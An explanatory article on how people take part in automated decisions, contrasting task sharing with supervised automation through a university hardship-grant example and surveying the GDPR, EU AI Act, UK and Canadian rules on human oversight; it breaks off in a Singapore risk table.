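# Human oversight levels in automated decision systems: sharing the task or supervising the algorithm

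## Task sharing and supervised automation

An automated decision system is software that makes or prepares decisions about people or cases. Some systems follow fixed rules written by a programmer, such as an income limit for a benefit, while others use a model trained on past cases. Examination boards use them to mark scripts, hospitals to pick out scans that need a closer look, and public agencies to settle claims. Official definitions are broad. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes systems with and without artificial intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also covers software that only shows an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation.

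Organisations that use these systems usually want people to keep some part in the decisions, and they can arrange this in two basic ways. In task sharing, a person must contribute before a decision can be made, either by doing a step in every case or by deciding some of the cases. In supervised automation, the algorithm decides by default, and a person can prevent, change or stop what it does.

### An example: hardship grants

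Suppose a university has a fund for students who have run out of money. Students apply online with bank statements, a tenancy agreement and a short explanation of what went wrong. An algorithm compares each application with past ones and scores it from 0 to 100 to estimate the chance that the student meets the fund's conditions.

In version A, an example of task sharing, a hardship officer opens every application, sees the score beside the documents, and awards or refuses the grant. No money or letter goes out until the officer has decided.

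Version B is supervised automation. In a nightly run, the software pays every applicant who scores 50 or more and refuses the rest. The officer has a screen that lists the day's decisions, and can stop a payment before the run or reverse a refusal after it.

If the officer falls ill for two weeks and nobody covers, applications in version A pile up, and some students miss their rent while they wait. In version B, students still hear back on time, but some of the answers are wrong and nobody is there to correct them. For example, the algorithm may count a large one-time transfer from a student's aunt, sent to pay for a laptop, as regular income and refuse the application.

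The university could also let the software decide applications with very high or very low scores and send the rest to the officer. Sending a case to a person to decide is called referral. It counts as task sharing because the referred cases wait for the officer's decision, but the officer has no part in the other cases unless also given the power to reverse the software's decisions.

### Gate and switch

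Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on the question that the officer's illness raises, which is whether the process still produces a decision if the person does nothing. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default, meaning when nobody outside it intervenes, and the person can still step in to prevent, change or override one. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. In version A the officer is in the loop, because no decision comes out if the officer does nothing. In version B the officer is on the loop, because the night run goes ahead anyway.

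A mandatory sign-off is the case most likely to mislead. If the university changes version A so that the software drafts the whole letter and the officer only spends a second or two clicking "approve", Baum and Laux still class the officer as a gate, because the letter has no effect without that click. If the letters instead leave at five o'clock unless the officer clicks "hold", the officer is a switch, even though the screen and the working day may look almost the same. By the same reasoning, a sign-off that the software treats as given after 48 hours of silence is not a gate, whatever the procedure manual calls it. Judging another organisation's arrangement therefore requires knowing what the software does when a deadline passes.

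A single system can use task sharing for one decision and supervised automation for another. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic, which the driver can overrule. Similarly, the hardship officer might have to confirm each applicant's identity before the software scores the application, but afterwards only be able to reverse the award. A person would be involved in every case but would not be deciding who gets the money.

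An officer in version B who reads a decision and leaves it alone makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux do not regard the reading as wasted, since the officer would have stopped a bad decision. When the officer does step in, the outcome depends on the officer, as every outcome does in version A. One reversed refusal is therefore not enough to identify which version was in use; that requires examining the cases in which no one intervened.

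Many authors use the two loop phrases in other ways. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply "human in the loop" to systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person keeps the final decision. By their usage, version B has a human in the loop and version A does not, which is the reverse of Baum and Laux's usage. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as means of oversight. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes the human-in-the-loop approach as keeping people able to intervene in every decision cycle, an ability that is a switch by the causal test.

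Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. It fits remote-controlled machines, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to motors, and an operator can join the circuit. A grant decision has no such return path. They quote a typical definition of "human in the loop", which requires human input "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They object that suppliers can use the phrase to suggest safety without saying what the person does. They would ask a designer, among other things, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction, which is the gate-and-switch question in other words. They also warn that this question covers only one of many dimensions, which include what the person can see and when.

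### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's older and better-known scheme has ten levels of automation. They proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the aim was to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but the report had never set out to provide it. The table paraphrases the wording in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which also applied the levels separately to four stages of a task. The right-hand column applies Baum and Laux's test.

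| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No decision |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No decision |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No decision |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No decision |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No decision |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time for a veto | Decision takes effect |
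| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person | Decision takes effect |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only on request | Decision takes effect |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Decision takes effect |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Decision takes effect |

Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6, though only one step on the scale, is a change of kind. Between levels 2 and 3, the list of options gets shorter, but the officer still makes the choice. Between levels 5 and 6, the effect of the officer's silence changes from blocking the grant to letting it through. The "approve" button in the altered version A belongs at level 5 and the five o'clock letter at level 6. Version B spans two levels, since the officer can veto a payment before the night run (level 6) but learns of a refusal only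 after it has gone out (level 7).

A higher level does not always mean less control, although at level 10 the person can no longer intervene. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person is told, and the scale does not specify whether someone who learns of a decision can still undo it. An officer at level 7 who can reverse any refusal with one click may have more control than an officer at level 6 who has ten seconds to object.

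### Three kinds of supervision

A person who holds a switch can use it at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of supervision on that basis.

Supervision during the decision, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, lets the person act before the decision takes effect, even after a delay of hours or days. The officer in version B does this when stopping a payment in the afternoon. Baum and Laux also include decisions that an organisation releases only after someone has reviewed them in a batch. That example fits poorly with their own rule about sign-off, because an officer who must release the batch before it can leave is a gate. The officer is a switch only if the batch leaves on schedule whether or not anyone has looked at it.

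In later review, or asynchronous supervision, a person examines decisions after they are made and changes how the system behaves from then on. The hardship officer might read a sample of last month's refusals, notice that students with irregular wages do badly, and have the model corrected, which helps next month's applicants. An officer who reopens a single refusal a week later does something in between that the scheme does not cover neatly, because the correction reaches the right student but only after the rent was due.

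Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case of later review for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and its 159 students, and commented on at least five conversations a week. The students had already received the assistant's answers. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the comments before letting them shape what students saw, so the comments were fed into the system only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work had any effect, and a redesigned screen did not resolve this. Faas and colleagues conclude that the problem was the oversight itself, because there was no closed feedback loop between the tutors' comments and the assistant's behaviour. It was a small study of one course, but the point also applies to the hardship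 fund, where the review corrects nothing if nobody acts on the monthly sample.

In anticipatory supervision, people set limits in advance on what the system may do. The university might bar the software from paying more than £1,500 in one grant or from spending more than a tenth of the fund in a week. These limits work without anyone watching individual cases. Every design choice restricts later behaviour in some way, so Baum and Laux count a limit as supervision only if it concerns a particular use of a system in operation and people can revise it in the light of results. They treat a restriction that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. Anticipatory supervision matters most where a system acts too fast for anyone to react. A driver cannot correct an emergency stop while it happens, but may be able to adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes.

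### What the person does with the power

In an override, a person replaces the algorithm's output with another decision. This is the simplest use of a switch, and Herrmann describes several others. The officer could reject a decision and let the process resume when a missing document arrives. They could change the data or a threshold for one case, for instance by telling the software to ignore the aunt's transfer, and they could test a change before applying it. They could also change the rule for a type of future case, or adjust several connected cases together, which matters when a fund is nearly empty and one award means another refusal. Herrmann wants such interventions to be temporary and exceptional. If officers have to correct the same mistake every week, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

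People may have formal authority to override an algorithm but be unable to use it in practice. The EDPS describes a Polish algorithm that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted job seekers into three categories to determine how much support they received. Client advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged overrides or forbade them, and advisers who were forbidden to override the algorithm arguably had no real power to do so.

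An officer who cannot read everything needs to know where the algorithm is likely to be wrong. Confidence scores are calibrated when the stated probability of being right matches how often the algorithm is right. When version B pays applicants who score 80, about 80 in 100 of them should turn out to meet the fund's conditions. If only 60 do, the officer will check the wrong cases. The EDPS recommends that systems show confidence scores. It also warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a person by itself. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue unless its designers built in a handover.

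Automation bias is the tendency to accept an algorithm's output without enough checking. *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* (Barot, 2024), a review from the laboratory of the French data protection authority, describes the opposite fault, in which people reject an algorithm's suggestions on principle. Either attitude can produce worse results than the algorithm alone.

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without judging them. An officer who approves every draft letter in two seconds is a gate, since no letter leaves without the click, but the letters are the same ones the software would have sent alone. The causal test can establish whether the process needs the person, but not whether the person changes any decisions. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham's police force introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody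 or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's rating. Where people rely heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly.

Baum and Laux reach a similar view by different reasoning. They reserve "overseer" for a person whom the organisation has systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. Oversight in this sense is a demanding form of the switch. An untrained officer with a "hold" button has the position but not the preparation, and so is not an overseer. A person who clicks "approve" without thinking is a gate but oversees nothing. A well-prepared person with a switch may protect applicants better, which affects how one reads European law.

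Baum and Laux add a second dimension, how the person arrives at a judgement. In a complementary arrangement, the person could have reached the same judgement without the system, as when a judge weighs a risk score against their own reading of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the person depends on the system to reach the judgement, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. The difference is one of degree, and a complementary arrangement can become more hybrid without anyone noticing. A hardship officer who has worked with the scores for three years may have learned to judge hardship by the same factors the model uses, and may continue to do so even when overriding a particular score. Such an officer is less able to notice what the model leaves out. This can happen to both gates and switches, although Baum and Laux expect it more often in gates, who work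 with the system constantly.

### One person in both roles

An organisation can give both roles to one person, and a small office may have nobody else. The officer in version A might use the score to decide every application and also be responsible for noticing when the scoring goes wrong. They would then have to judge from outside a process that includes their own work. An officer who has followed the scores for a year has a reason not to report that the scores are poor, because the report would cast doubt on hundreds of their own decisions. Daily use also makes the officer familiar with the system, which helps them spot odd results but makes it harder to question the usual ones.

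Baum and Laux suggest two ways to reduce the conflict. One is to have someone elsewhere in the organisation, who does not decide grants, review the overall pattern of decisions. At the university, a colleague in another department could compare refusal rates between groups of students each term. The other is to design the work so that it brings out disagreement between the person and the software. The officer might decide one application in twenty before seeing the score, and the software would then show where the score and the officer's decision differ. Baum and Laux do not expect either measure to remove the conflict, and the first requires a second person with time to do the review.

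## The human involvement that the law requires

Before the university chooses between the two versions of its hardship fund, it has to know whether the law allows both. For a decision in the European Union, four questions lead to the legal minimum:

1. Does the decision significantly affect a person?
2. Does software make it alone?
3. Is the use on the EU's list of high-risk uses of AI?
4. If it is, what must the people who oversee the system be able to do?

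The first two questions come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the other two from the EU AI Act. The two laws apply together, so a system that complies with one can still violate the other. Similar questions apply in the United Kingdom and Canada, but the legal boundaries differ.

### Whether the decision is significant

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have a legal effect on a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit to which the law entitles someone has a legal effect. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 give examples of decisions with similarly significant effects, such as those about credit, health services, jobs and university admission. Refusing a student a hardship grant also has such an effect if the student cannot pay the rent without it, but a mark that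 software gives on a practice quiz for revision does not.

Article 22 covers more than refusals, so an automatic award may also count. It also applies to software that doesn't use AI. A program that applies a fixed income limit to a student's personal data falls under the article in the same way as a trained model.

### Whether software decides alone

People have a right under Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can be in breach even if nobody has objected.

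Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the prohibition in Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For the involvement to count, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement hardly more than symbolic.

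The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes the score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend.

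The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from the agency, which did.

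The ruling matters to anyone who buys or sells scores. If an outside company scores the hardship applications and the officer in version A follows the score nearly every time, the company may be taking automated decisions, even though the officer approves every letter before it goes out. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An organisation that wants to argue that its staff make the decisions therefore needs records of how often they depart from the score and what they looked at when they agreed with it.

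### The exceptions, and a proposal to widen one

Software may take a significant decision about a person on its own only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law sets the safeguards.

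Version B has trouble with all three. A grant is hardly necessary for a contract of study, and a university cannot pass a law to authorise its own decisions. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when a student needs money for rent and has no other way to apply. The university could solve the consent problem by letting every applicant choose to have an officer decide. The university also invites students to explain on the form what went wrong, and many will describe an illness. Health data are a special category under the GDPR, so software may base a decision on them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

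The contract exception may become easier to use. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes. According to Mondaq's summary, the proposal would let software take a decision necessary for a contract whether or not a person could have taken it. The 2018 guidelines currently interpret "necessary" narrowly, and an organisation cannot rely on the exception if it has a workable, less intrusive method. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would also move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

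Member states then revised the text in the Council of the EU. EDRi welcomed their first draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. By 21 May, a later compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had restored the point about contracts in a recital (an explanatory paragraph). Like the present law, the recital describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It adds that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could also take it, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective methods.

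Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The agreed wording is in the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26. The mandate is not law, and talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* is due in February. An organisation choosing an arrangement now should therefore plan for Article 22 as it stands.

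### Whether the use is high-risk

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that merely carries out rules written by people. For the rest, Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk. Four of them concern education and vocational training:

- deciding on access or admission, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's further learning;
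- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to enter;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list therefore includes AI systems that mark final examinations or watch candidates through a webcam. The hardship fund fits none of the four, but it could fall under another entry, which covers systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to judge eligibility for essential public assistance. That depends on whether the university acts as a public authority and whether its grants are essential assistance, and a university in doubt about either needs legal advice.

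A use on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system does not materially influence the outcome. For example, it may do a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type, or check the language of a decision that a person has already made. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as a model that scores students from their bank statements. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's finances, health or performance at work.

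The duties that follow do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026 and covers education, among other fields, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For high-risk AI built into products under EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a university that already lets software refuse grants gets no extra time to comply with it.

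### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

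- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

If the hardship fund counted as high-risk, the officer's screen in version B would have to change. The officer can stop a single payment and reverse a refusal, which covers the fourth ability, but has no way to halt the whole night run when something is clearly wrong. A list of names and amounts would also not show that the software had mistaken the aunt's transfer for income.

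Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish job centres described earlier, with their overworked advisers and managers who forbade overrides, would have struggled to meet that standard. A deployer must also:

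- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report to the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

A university that builds its own model can be provider and deployer at once, and then owes both sets of duties.

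Neither article sets a minimum catch rate (the share of the system's wrong decisions that the overseer must correct) or a maximum number of cases per overseer. Baum and Laux consider such thresholds hard to specify because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" and the result of oversight depends on the technology, the person and the workplace together. An organisation has to set its own figures and be ready to defend them.

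### A gate in one law and a switch in the other

Baum and Laux argue that the two laws require different kinds of involvement. Article 22 only rules out decisions based solely on automated processing. The natural way to comply is with a gate, and on the wording alone, a person who clicks "approve" without thinking would be enough. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which in their account means a switch and a person prepared to use it. They conclude that good supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 appears to require. In support, they cite experiments by Green and Chen in which people formally had the final say, but algorithmic risk assessments changed their decisions and sometimes made them worse or less fair.

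The argument is convincing about the wording of Article 22 but less so about the law in practice. The 2018 guidelines, the Amsterdam judgment and SCHUFA all assess human involvement by the person's influence on the outcome rather than their formal position. Under those readings, a careless gate also fails Article 22. Baum and Laux limit their claim to the wording and say their analysis does not settle when a score counts as a decision. Their criticism is therefore best read as a criticism of the drafting, because the legislator left the important condition to regulators and courts. An organisation that relied on the text alone would take a serious legal risk.

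Each article also contains some of the role that Baum and Laux find in the other. When software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, Article 22 gives the affected person a right to human intervention afterwards. This works as a switch, but the applicant has to ask someone to use it, so it doesn't help a student who accepts a wrong refusal. Article 14 mentions systems that only make recommendations to human decision-makers, who are gates. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Baum and Laux can accommodate these cases because they accept that one person may hold both roles.

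Excellent supervision does not cure a breach of Article 22. If version B refuses 300 students overnight and a well-trained officer later reverses the 20 worst mistakes, software alone still refused the other 280, so the university needs one of the article's three exceptions for them.

The case is harder when an officer reads every file carefully but the letters go out at five o'clock unless the officer holds them. By the causal test, the officer contributes nothing to a letter that is not held. Yet the officer fits the guidelines' description of meaningful oversight by someone with the authority to change the decision. SCHUFA does not settle whether this involvement is enough. The university can avoid the question with little extra work by having the officer release each letter, since the officer already reads the files.

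### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In the EU, this condition appears only in guidelines and case law. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

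The larger change is that the UK now generally permits significant automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A modified form of the old restrictions still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on special categories of data, such as health data.

A British university could therefore run version B without asking for consent, as long as it provided these safeguards and had an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The free-text box would also be a problem here, because the stricter rule applies to any application where the software takes account of a student's description of an illness. The university could have the software ignore the box, which would make its decisions worse, or send the officer every application that mentions health.

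The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, explains meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must take an active part and have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They must also weigh the recommendation alongside all available data and other relevant factors. The ICO wrote this for the old Article 22 and placed the guidance under review when the Act became law. The description remains a sensible working standard, but an organisation should check for a newer version before relying on the details. Britain has no general counterpart to Article 14, although a sector's regulator may require more, as Ofqual does for exam marking in England.

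### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and bases the human involvement it requires on the stakes of the decision. It covers software that only assists an officer, so a department could not avoid it by choosing version A. Before using a system, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with about a hundred questions, and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels.

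| Level | Share of the maximum score | Expected effects | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Software or a person |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Software or a person |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A person |

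At levels III and IV, the department must also define points in the process where people intervene. The level determines other duties too, such as how much outside review the system needs.

Suppose a federal department ran the hardship fund as version B. Several questions about effects have four possible answers, worth one to four points. Officials might judge that a wrong refusal is "likely reversible" because the department can pay later (two points), that its effects last for months (two points), and that it has a high impact on the student's economic interests (three points). Other questions concern the project, the algorithm and the data. If all the answers together come to 58% of the maximum, the fund is at level III. A person must then make every final decision, so version B is not allowed.

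The department also scores its precautions, such as consultation, testing for bias and keeping an audit trail. If they earn at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the first score:

58% × 0.85 = 49.3%

The fund drops to level II, so the software may decide alone. With a first score of 60%, the same deduction would give 51%, and the fund would stay at level III. If the precautions earned 79% of their points, there would be no deduction.

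A few points on a questionnaire can therefore determine whether a person has to decide each case. Anyone reviewing a published assessment that ends just below 51% should check the score before the deduction and the evidence for the precautions. These precautions include letting staff override the system and logging the overrides, so adding an override option can help a department qualify for the deduction that removes the requirement for a person to decide each case.

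## Choosing between the two arrangements

Where the law allows both arrangements, an organisation has to choose between them on other grounds. It can do so in five steps:

1. Split the decision into stages and note which ones software could do.
2. Separate outcomes whose mistakes do different kinds of damage, such as awards and refusals.
3. For each outcome, compare the harm done while a case waits for a person with the harm done by a wrong decision that takes effect before anyone has looked at it.
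4. Check whether the people available could improve the decision, given their time, skills and information.
5. Consider whether a person should decide even if the software would make fewer mistakes.

The third step usually matters most. When staff are short, as when the officer was ill in the example, task sharing leaves cases waiting in a queue, while supervised automation keeps deciding cases and its mistakes go uncorrected.

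### The four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The two versions of the hardship fund differ only at the third stage, where the officer chooses in version A and the software chooses in version B. In both versions, software does most of the work at the other stages. A university that wants to save staff time can therefore automate much of the process and still leave the choice to the officer. It could instead have the officer phone students about unexplained transfers and leave everything after the call, including the choice, to the software.

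Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by how it affects the people who work with it, including their workload, their awareness of the situation and the skills they may lose. They would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. An organisation that starts with the software's accuracy reverses this order, and may find out late that it has left its staff with a job nobody can do well.

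*Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design* (Crowston and Bolici, 2020) uses the four stages to describe three ways of working with a trained model. In decision support, the software analyses a case and a person chooses. In blended decision making, the software decides some cases and leaves the rest to a person. In full automation, it handles every case while a person sets its parameters, monitors it and perhaps intervenes. The first two are forms of task sharing, and the third is supervised automation if the person can intervene.

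They also warn that tasks depend on one another. Technicians who answer users' problem reports learn from them when a computer system is getting worse. If software answers all the reports, the technicians need another way to find out. Similarly, a hardship officer who reads applications might notice in October that a payroll error has left forty students with campus jobs unpaid. In version B, those forty applications might look like ordinary requests from students who are short of money.

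### What levels and stages leave out

Critics of levels of automation start from this dependence. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Coactive Design* (2014) that designers should look first at how people and machines rely on each other while they work. Each side needs to observe the other, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary. A plan that gives "analysis" to the software and "choice" to the officer doesn't specify how they will do any of this. The officer may have no way to see why a score is low, or to tell the software that the aunt's transfer was a gift for a laptop.

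Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes people assume that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions and thinks many systems should have plenty of both. For example, a surgical robot automates a great deal while letting the surgeon cut more precisely. Similarly, a hardship system could decide cases by default and still let the officer correct how it treats family transfers, preview the correction's effect on last month's cases and apply it to everyone.

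Either the human or the algorithm can have too much control. Boeing left an automatic flight-control function of the 737 MAX out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it manually. But aircraft also have interlocks that stop a pilot from engaging reverse thrust before the plane is on the ground. The hardship software could similarly block an officer from paying one student twice, even in version A.

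Unlike Johnson, Shneiderman rejects the description of computers as teammates or partners, and wants designers to treat them as tools that people operate. For someone choosing an arrangement, this disagreement matters less than their shared view that a label such as "level 5" does not describe a working relationship. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of levels and stages may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and want research to move from artificial situations to real workplaces. The four stages are still useful for listing the work, as long as the organisation also writes down what people and the system need from each other at every handover.

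### What pushes the choice each way

A decision should normally wait for a person if getting it wrong would do serious and lasting damage. Canada's impact levels make this a rule. A decision is easier to reverse than its effects. The officer in version B can turn a refusal into an award in a minute, but a student who has already given up a room does not get it back. Somebody also has to discover the mistake, and although a student may complain about being wrongly refused, a student who is wrongly paid has no reason to.

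Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend a person in the loop for high and medium risks and a person on the loop for low ones. They also note that human review causes delay, which can do harm in an emergency. Their rule is a reasonable starting point, but it is based mainly on the stakes. If the reviewer cannot improve on the software's decisions, review makes the applicant wait longer without protecting them.

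High volume favours supervised automation. Suppose the hardship officer needs 12 minutes for each application and has six hours a day for them, enough for 30. If 40 arrive every day at the start of term, the queue grows by 10 a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. A student who applies then waits nearly seven working days. The university should find out what a second officer would cost for that month before concluding that it has to automate.

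Speed is a harder problem to solve with money. An airbag inflates too fast for anyone to review the decision, and the lack of review does not make its software any safer. Shneiderman wants such systems to have extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use, because there is no time for a person to step in.

The organisation should compare the accuracy of the software alone with that of the software and its actual staff together. Suppose the software decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. An officer reviews them all and corrects 40 of the mistakes, but also changes 5% of the 900 right decisions into wrong ones, which adds 45 mistakes. Having the officer review every application would therefore slow the decisions and raise the number of mistakes slightly, from 100 to 105.

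Some features of the work suggest whether a person or a machine is likely to do better. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers machine decisions plausible where an authority takes many decisions of one kind and has enough past cases to make good predictions. Crowston and Bolici expect software to handle stable, routine tasks but to perform poorly where exceptions are common or the task keeps changing. For example, a model trained before a sharp rise in local rents would assess hardship poorly afterwards.

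The need for facts that only a person can obtain is a reason to share the task, often at the first stage. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that even a highly accurate rule may not suit a particular person, so the decision-maker should take care to rule out an exception before applying it, and more care when the risk of harm is higher. An officer who only reads the same bank statement as the software is not well placed to do this, but may learn what the transfer was for by phoning the student for two minutes.

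Software can repeat the same error across many cases, which also affects the choice. If 40 of 2,000 student applicants have received a large family transfer and the software counts each transfer as income, it may wrongly refuse all 40. Five officers reading the files would probably not all make that mistake. But the software's consistency also makes a fault easier to find and correct. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that identical decisions across thousands of cases leave a pattern that people can test. An organisation that expects repeated errors should have someone examine groups of decisions, whichever arrangement it chooses. It should also introduce the system gradually, so that a fault affects few people before anyone finds it.

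Staff shortages favour supervised automation, but less than they seem to. Sharing the task requires enough people every working day, with cover for illness. Supervision may need fewer hours, but the supervisor must still recognise a bad decision, and officers who no longer decide cases may lose that skill. A university that adopts supervised automation to save an officer's salary may have nobody left who can supervise it after a few years. To maintain the skill, it could have people decide some cases in full and count those hours as part of the cost of supervised automation.

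A person's decision is not always easier to explain and contest than an algorithm's. An applicant can ask an officer to explain their reasoning but cannot question software in the same way. However, *Beyond Explanation* notes that if software gives a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, one can change a single fact and see whether the result changes, which human judgement rarely allows. To contest a decision, the student needs either access to such a test or a usable explanation, as well as a person with the power to reverse the result. Supervised automation can provide all of this, but task sharing has the advantage when the student needs to answer an objection before the decision takes effect.

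### Singapore's matrix and its framework for AI agents

Several of these considerations appear in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, whose second edition Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued in 2020. With a "human in the loop", a decision takes effect only if a person approves it. With a "human over the loop", a person supervises the system and can intervene. The framework adds a third arrangement, human out of the loop, in which nobody can override the system. Under the framework, organisations first decide what they want from the AI, then weigh that aim against the risks using a matrix of the probability and severity of harm. The examples below place hardship decisions in the matrix's four cells.

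| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | A well-tested model refuses money that a student needs to stay enrolled | The same model judges a group of students who are missing from its past cases |
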